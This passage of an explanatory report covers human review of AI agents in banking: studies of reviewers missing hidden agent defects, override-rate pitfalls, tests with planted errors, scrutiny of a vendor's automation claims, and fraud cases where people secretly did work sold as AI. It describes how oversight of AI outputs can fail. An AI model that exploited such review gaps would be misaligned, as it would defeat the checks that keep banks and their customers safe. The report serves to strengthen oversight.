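An agent may hand over a ten-page file, where a mistake is much harder to see than in a single score. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) recorded what 36 people did and where they looked during programming tasks with an agent that sometimes succeeded, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that didn't expose the problem, or saw evidence of it and misread it. A credit officer could similarly check Northgate's ratios and miss the insurance payout included in its profit.

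Showing reviewers every step the agent took may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking records of an agent's actions. With a long, detailed display, they missed small errors that had serious effects. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and feel more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A bank that relied on its staff's opinions of such a display would probably overestimate how much it improved review.

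Doctors using AI show a similar mix of gains and mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI as either a first or a second opinion. In both arrangements, doctors did better than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than AI alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both gains and mistakes in its title.

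Researchers have also registered trials with loan officers. In *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, they plan to give randomly chosen officers an assistant built from general AI models and the bank's lending records. In *Generative AI and Technology Adoption in Organizations*, Castro et al. (2026) will measure the quality of credit assessments at a bank that has introduced a generative AI tool. However, they are randomising which branches have a designated colleague to help with the tool, so their results won't show whether the tool improves officers' decisions.

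### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably whether reviewers know something the model doesn't. The Chinese loan officers had met the applicants, while the professionals in the European experiment saw only what the AI had seen. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern among radiologists. AI predictions didn't improve their performance on average, but information about the patient's context did. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also overlooked how much the AI's predictions overlapped with that judgment, so they could count the same evidence twice.

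Some human adjustments draw on less private knowledge than they seem to. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) found that algorithms using the financial figures and qualitative information in the loan file could replicate how managers at a large American bank adjusted risk scores for commercial loans. If a bank can predict its managers' adjustments from the file, it may be able to build the useful ones into the score.

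Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that a better AI gives people less reason to pay attention, so the combined result of person and AI can be worse than with a weaker AI. A careful reviewer who spends three minutes on each case finds a mistake every half hour on average if one recommendation in ten is wrong, but only every five hours if one in a hundred is wrong, and attention would understandably fade over such long gaps.

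Finally, the people in these studies had different incentives. Sellers competing for a customer may accept more risk to win an order, which looks like bad judgment if researchers measure only credit risk. But having the final say doesn't always lead to bad overrides. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) found that bankers giving investment advice at a large European savings bank didn't override the AI's output inefficiently when they had the final say.

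### Ways to improve review

A bank can give reviewers more time per case by sending them only uncertain cases. If the reviewer with 800 cases reads only the 80 least certain, each case gets six minutes. This works only if the system's confidence estimates are well calibrated, and the raw ones from Tiwari's scoring model weren't. Even with good estimates, confident mistakes such as the refusal of Northgate would get through. The bank could replace ten of the 80 with randomly chosen confident cases, which would catch few confident mistakes but help show how common they are.

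Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to use AI advice properly, it is best to assign each case to either a person or the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. From July 2027, European banks will have less freedom to leave new accounts to AI alone, because the law will require a person's involvement.

Another remedy is for reviewers to make their own judgment before they see the recommendation. This reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). But reviewers then have to work from the original file. If that takes the old 12 minutes, they are back to 40 cases a day and the agent has saved no time. This approach makes more sense for large loans or a daily sample. It also wouldn't help people who already ignore good advice, as many did in the European experiment.

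*Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A link to the court record is therefore likely to help the credit manager more than a persuasive paragraph about Northgate's finances.

The merchant could test the manager directly by slipping 50 files with known mistakes into the queue and removing them before any decision takes effect. If the manager catches 40, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. The mistakes need to be as subtle as real ones, or the test will be too easy. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. A bank therefore can't assume that experience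 will fix a low catch rate.

A second reviewer can catch errors the first one misses. If each independently catches 80% of errors, only 4% get past both. But two people who read the same misleading summary will tend to miss the same errors, and the second may check less carefully if they can see the first one's signature. Adding a second review without adding staff also cuts the time for each reading from 36 seconds to 18. The second reviewer would add more by checking a few files against the original records.

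Some banks also evaluate their agents regularly, much as they do their staff. At BNY, a supervisor assigns each "digital employee" its tasks and reviews its output, according to Microsoft's *The making of a Frontier Firm*. Business Chief's *BNY CEO* adds that human managers give the agents performance reviews. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) describes an agent that drafts a reply to a fund manager about an unsettled transfer. A human manager reviews the reply before it goes out. DBS, a Singaporean bank that has turned its best bankers' know-how into software, also limits its agents' autonomy, according to the same article.

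BNY's open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80%, PYMNTS reports. That is good evidence of faster work, but it doesn't show how often managers correct the drafts or what they miss. Regular evaluation can reveal patterns that nobody would notice in a single case, such as an agent often picking the wrong company after a name change. But evaluation can't stop the first few mistakes from reaching customers, so a bank still needs some checks before decisions take effect.

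### What an override rate can show

The override rate is the fraction of reviewed recommendations that the human reviewer changes. Suppose three offices each review 1,000 recommendations.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong ones the reviewer corrects | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Right ones the reviewer spoils | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| Override rate | 1.8% | 1.8% | 11.6% |
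| Wrong final decisions | 6 | 86 | 104 |

Offices A and B have the same low override rate, but A has a good agent and an attentive reviewer who catches 80% of its errors, while B has a poor agent and a reviewer who catches 16%. Office C's reviewer looks the most independent but makes the results much worse, because the agent alone would have made only 20 wrong decisions. If the bank set a minimum override rate to prove that its reviewers were paying attention, it would encourage them to act like Office C's reviewer.

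An override rate also depends on which cases it includes. Chen and colleagues studied only approved loans, and the model had recommended refusing 61% of them. If the officers refused as many applications as they approved, always in agreement with the model, they reversed its yes-or-no recommendation in only about 30% of all cases. The rate would be higher if it counted changes to the amount or interest rate.

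A drop in the override rate from 5% to 1% in a year is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or the reviewers may be checking less carefully. The bank can test this by planting equally difficult errors in the reviewers' cases at the start and end of the year. If reviewers catch 80% both times, the agent has probably improved, but if their catch rate falls from 80% to 16%, the lower override rate isn't good evidence of improvement.

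## How to check a claim about a deployment

A bank that already uses an agent can plant errors to see how well its staff review the agent's work. Before choosing an agent, a bank often has little evidence except the vendor's figures, and most British firms that buy AI rely on vendors' assurances.

On 18 June 2026, Dun & Bradstreet (2026) announced new agents for checking customers and suppliers. Buyers can use them inside D&B Risk Analytics, the company's compliance platform, or through MCP in Claude. The press release reports up to 20 times the review capacity, 70–96% less processing time, 50–90% fewer false positives, and false positives resolved up to 700% faster.

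### Converting the figures

Three of these figures describe speed, but in different units. A cut in time converts to speed as follows:

*speed compared with before = 1 ÷ (1 − cut in time)*

A 70% cut leaves 30% of the time, so the work goes about 3.3 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.3). The table puts all the speed claims on the same scale, assuming capacity rises only because each task takes less time.

| Claim | Speed | Cut in time | A 100-minute task now takes |
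|---|---|---|---|
| 70% less time | 3.3 times | 70% | 30 minutes |
| 90% less time | 10 times | 90% | 10 minutes |
| 96% less time | 25 times | 96% | 4 minutes |
| 20 times the capacity | 20 times | 95% | 5 minutes |
| 700% faster | 8 times | 87.5% | 12.5 minutes |

Taken literally, "700% faster" means eight times the original speed, because the 700% is added to the original 100%. It is the largest number in the press release, but a 96% cut in time means 25 times the original speed, which is about three times as fast.

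The table includes 90% because Dun & Bradstreet promises a reduction of 70–90% in its opening paragraph and 70–96% further down. A 90% reduction means working 10 times as fast, and a 96% reduction means working 25 times as fast. Perhaps the first range is typical and the second includes an exceptional case, but the company doesn't explain.

The headline, "from Days to Seconds", describes a much larger cut in time than any of the figures. If a check used to take two eight-hour days, a 96% cut would leave 38 minutes of work. Getting it down to 30 seconds would require a 99.95% cut. The headline may describe a single task, such as looking up a company's owners, while the percentages describe whole files.

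An "up to" claim also needs care, because one customer is enough to make it true. If one customer in a hundred reached 20 times its old capacity and the other 99 only doubled theirs, the average would be about 2.2 times.

### What Dun & Bradstreet left out

Dun & Bradstreet doesn't name the customers behind these figures or give the number of customers or files. It attributes the figures to "early results compared against industry benchmarks" but doesn't identify the benchmarks.

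The choice of baseline can make an agent appear to save time when it hasn't. Suppose the industry benchmark for a KYC file is ten hours, and a bank takes three hours both before and after installing the agent. Its processing time is 70% below the benchmark, but comparing it with the bank's own earlier performance would show no improvement.

It is also unclear which work the company timed. Suppose a file takes ten hours, six of them spent on searches that the agent can do. A 96% cut in those six hours leaves about 14 minutes of searching, so with the other four hours the file takes 4.24 hours. That is a cut of 58%, which makes the bank 2.4 times as fast rather than 25 times. If the ten hours include waiting for Northgate to send a document, the agent may not shorten the wait much.

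The most serious omission is that Dun & Bradstreet gives no figure for the real matches its agents miss. Any vendor can reduce false positives by 90% by making the matching strict enough, but stricter matching may also miss sanctioned customers. A 90% reduction is believable, because the larger language models in Allen and Hatfield's sanctions test achieved a reduction on that scale without missing more real matches, but that test used a different system.

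The press release quotes one outsider, an analyst at the research firm IDC. He says automation could help smaller companies that can't afford compliance programmes, which is a comment on the market, not on the results.

### What happens "without human intervention"

Alex Zuck, who runs Dun & Bradstreet's risk business, says that finding a company's ultimate owner used to mean searching registries and piecing documents together by hand. He says Dun & Bradstreet can now do this "and more in seconds" and deliver the results to clients "without human intervention". That is plausible for a lookup in a database that already holds the ownership links. But delivering Northgate's ownership chart to a bank only prepares for the decision on whether to accept Northgate, which the bank still has to make.

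Elsewhere in the press release, Dun & Bradstreet says that automating routine tasks frees teams "to focus on the decisions that matter", which suggests that people still make the final decisions. If so, a bank could get everything the company describes and still have an automation share of zero.

Dun & Bradstreet says its agents can automate "resolving false positives", which could mean that they close alerts on their own or that they propose closures for an analyst to confirm. A buyer should ask which the company means.

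### Seven questions

The same questions apply to any claim of this kind. The last column of the table gives answers from an imaginary bank.

| Question | What Dun & Bradstreet published | A more useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision? | Onboarding, screening and due diligence in general | Whether to accept small British companies as customers |
| Which level of automation? | No clear answer | Review by exception |
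| Counted how? | No automation share | 2,400 of 3,000 final decisions took effect with no person judging the case |
| Against what baseline? | Unnamed industry benchmarks | The bank's own analysts, on similar files, in the previous quarter |
| With what errors? | Fewer false positives, but no figure for missed matches | The agent missed 3 of 300 planted matches |
| Measured by whom? | Not stated | The bank's internal auditors |
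| Live or pilot? | The product is on sale, but the results are "early" | Live since January |

Upstart's figure of 91% for fully automated loans does better on this test because it concerns live lending and the company publishes its definition. Dun & Bradstreet's figures may be just as accurate, but readers can't find out what they measure.

Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, recommend treating claims of AI adoption with some skepticism, because there is no clear definition of adoption and no clear way to measure the return on investment.

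### When people did the work

How a company counts human intervention can determine whether its claim about automation is accurate. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, concerns a company that sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%, but it counted only intervention by restaurant staff, while workers in countries such as the Philippines and India were entering the orders.

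In the first version of Presto's own technology, these workers entered every order. In a more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, they entered about 70%, so about 30% were completed without a person. An executive had warned colleagues that the AI was "doing NONE of the work". Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product* (Perera, 2025) reports that the settlement was non-monetary.

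Customer checks could have the same problem. If a vendor's analysts in another country trace Northgate's owners, the bank's staff never handle the file, and the bank may believe it has bought software when it has outsourced the work. So a buyer who hears "without human intervention" should ask whether the claim also covers the vendor's employees and contractors.

The best-known case is Nate, a shopping app that was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any retailer's website. In April 2025, US authorities brought criminal and civil cases against its founder, Albert Saniger. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), he raised more than $42 million from investors while contract workers, mainly in the Philippines, placed the orders by hand.

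One investor came close to the right question by asking about the failure rate "in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied that success ranged from 93% to 97%, but only for "the automation piece", and assuming users who represented the entire world. Because of those conditions, his answer wasn't a count of real orders. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders at the time. The investor could have followed up by asking how many of last month's orders a person had handled, and by asking to see the log.

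The investor's employee also tried the app and the purchase went through, but that didn't show whether software or a person had completed it. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave staff a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that they could complete those orders promptly. An order from an unknown address outside working hours would have been a better test. A bank testing a KYC agent can submit companies the vendor doesn't expect and check whether the answers slow down at night.

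The criminal allegations are similar. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that Nate's true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Nate's dashboard displayed this rate, but Saniger allegedly restricted access to it and called the data a trade secret. After a 2022 news report exposed the contractors, he allegedly told investors they were only a "human-in-the-loop" for tasks such as unusual cases, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Evolution of AI Washing Enforcement*. People usually take that phrase to mean that someone supervises the system, but a company can also use it when people do all the work.

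Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and the charges are unproven. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's June briefing, describes both cases as in their early stages. In the criminal case, pretrial motions were due in September and the court had set a status conference for 5 November. The firm considers this the first case about misleading AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement, so it may show how far the law on such claims reaches.

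Other cases have ended in settlements or convictions. Quinn Emanuel reports that in 2024 the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 to settle findings that they had advertised AI capabilities they didn't have. The former chief executive of Kubient, which sold AI software for detecting advertising fraud, pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. The SEC alleges that he fabricated the product's results. A California jury found that the founder of Block Bits, a cryptocurrency start-up, had falsely told investors that its automatic trading platform was running, according to Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud*.

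These cases show which kinds of evidence are easy to fake. They don't show how common exaggeration is among vendors of credit, KYC or supplier risk software, because none of these companies sold it.

### Which evidence to trust

The table ranks six kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest. The order is rough, because detailed records from a customer may be more informative than a vague company filing.

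| Evidence | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Press release | Gives specific claims to check | The vendor chooses the figures |
| Named customer | Someone outside the vendor can answer questions | The vendor chooses the customer |
| Company filing | False statements can bring legal penalties | The company chooses the definitions |
| Supervisor's finding | The supervisor can demand internal records | Mostly covers failures |
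| Independent test on past cases | The tester has nothing to sell | The recorded outcomes may be wrong |
| Parallel run against people | Uses the buyer's own new cases | Slow, and misses errors that both sides make |

Even an honest customer may not know how well a system works. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 55% of the financial firms that answered the question found it hard to measure the value of AI. The share was 49% among small firms and 76% among those with more than 5,000 employees, though only 45 large firms answered, so the 95% confidence interval for their figure is about 61% to 86%. Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem, because 60% of the organisations furthest along in adopting AI also had difficulty. Yet 75% of firms surveyed said AI had made their back-office and operations staff more productive. Some of them must have been relying on impressions,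 which a vendor can easily present as testimonials.

Customers may also be fake. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes an April indictment of two former executives of iLearningEngines, which sold what it called an AI platform for training and education. Prosecutors allege that sham customers and contracts accounted for at least 90% of its reported revenue. Many of the customers were shell companies controlled by employees, friends or relatives. A buyer should ask for a full list of customers, choose which ones to call, and speak to the people who handle the files.

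iLearningEngines had put its inflated figures in a filing with the SEC, and Presto had also made misleading statements in its filings. A filing is still better evidence than a press release, because executives who sign a false one risk prosecution. It is most useful when it defines its terms. Debevoise advises companies to define "AI" and "agentic AI" precisely and to use the same definitions in engineering, legal and marketing departments. A buyer can ask to see them.

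Supervisors can get evidence that no buyer would see, such as the internal messages in the Presto case. But they don't routinely publish how accurate a bank's agents are, so the absence of a finding against a system isn't evidence that it works. Starling's sanctions list was incomplete for about five years before the bank itself discovered the fault.

An independent test on past cases can measure errors directly if the tester knows the right answers. For KYC files, the answer treated as right is often an earlier analyst's decision. If that analyst missed a sanctioned owner, the tester will mark an agent wrong for finding the owner.

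A parallel run avoids some of these problems. Suppose a bank gives the same 1,000 new company applications to the agent and its analysts, and neither side sees the other's answers. They make the same decision to accept or reject on 940. A senior officer reviews the remaining 60 with plenty of time and new evidence, and finds that the agent was wrong on 25 and the analysts on the other 35.

The bank also learns how long each side took on the same files, which is a much fairer baseline than an industry benchmark. But it learns nothing about mistakes both sides made in the other 940 files, so it has to check some of those too.

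### How many cases to check

A few hundred cases are enough to estimate how often something common happens. If a bank picks 300 decisions at random and finds from its logs that no person judged 240 of them, the estimated automation share is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 75% to 84%. A vendor who claims 95% automation would need to explain the difference.

Errors are rarer, so the same sample reveals less about them. Suppose the bank checks 300 random decisions and finds no errors. If the agent were wrong 1% of the time, the chance of such a clean sample would be:

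*0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%*

The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, there is a simple approximation:

*highest plausible error rate, if the check finds no errors ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases checked*

With 30 clean cases, the upper limit on the error rate is about 10%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. If the bank finds one error in 300 cases, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%. These limits assume that the bank, not the vendor, picks the cases and that the checker notices every error. If the checker notices only 80% of errors, the limit for 300 cases with no errors noticed is about 1.25%.

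An error rate below 1% is far too weak a guarantee for sanctions alerts, though it may be good enough for small trade credit limits. In the earlier example, screening raised 5,048 alerts, of which 48 were real matches, and the agent cleared 4,501. Even if a sample of 300 clearances contains no errors, 43 of the 4,501 could still be wrong, which would mean the agent had missed 43 of the 48 real matches. To have a 95% chance of finding a single wrongly cleared match, the bank would have to check 4,276 of the 4,501 clearances, so the agent would have saved it very little work.

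This is why the bank also has to plant known matches, and the mix matters. Suppose it plants 300, of which 250 are exact copies of names on the list and 50 are Arabic names in unusual English spellings. If the agent catches all 300, its miss rate is probably below 1.2% for the exact copies, but it could be as high as about 6% for the Arabic names, because there were only 50 of them. The bank should plant the most matches of the kinds it most fears missing, including companies whose sanctioned owner is hidden behind a holding company.

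A carmaker can test a supplier-risk agent by giving it the files of suppliers that failed, as they stood six months before the failure, mixed with the files of suppliers that survived. It should change the names and other identifying details, in case the language model was trained on text that reveals which suppliers failed.
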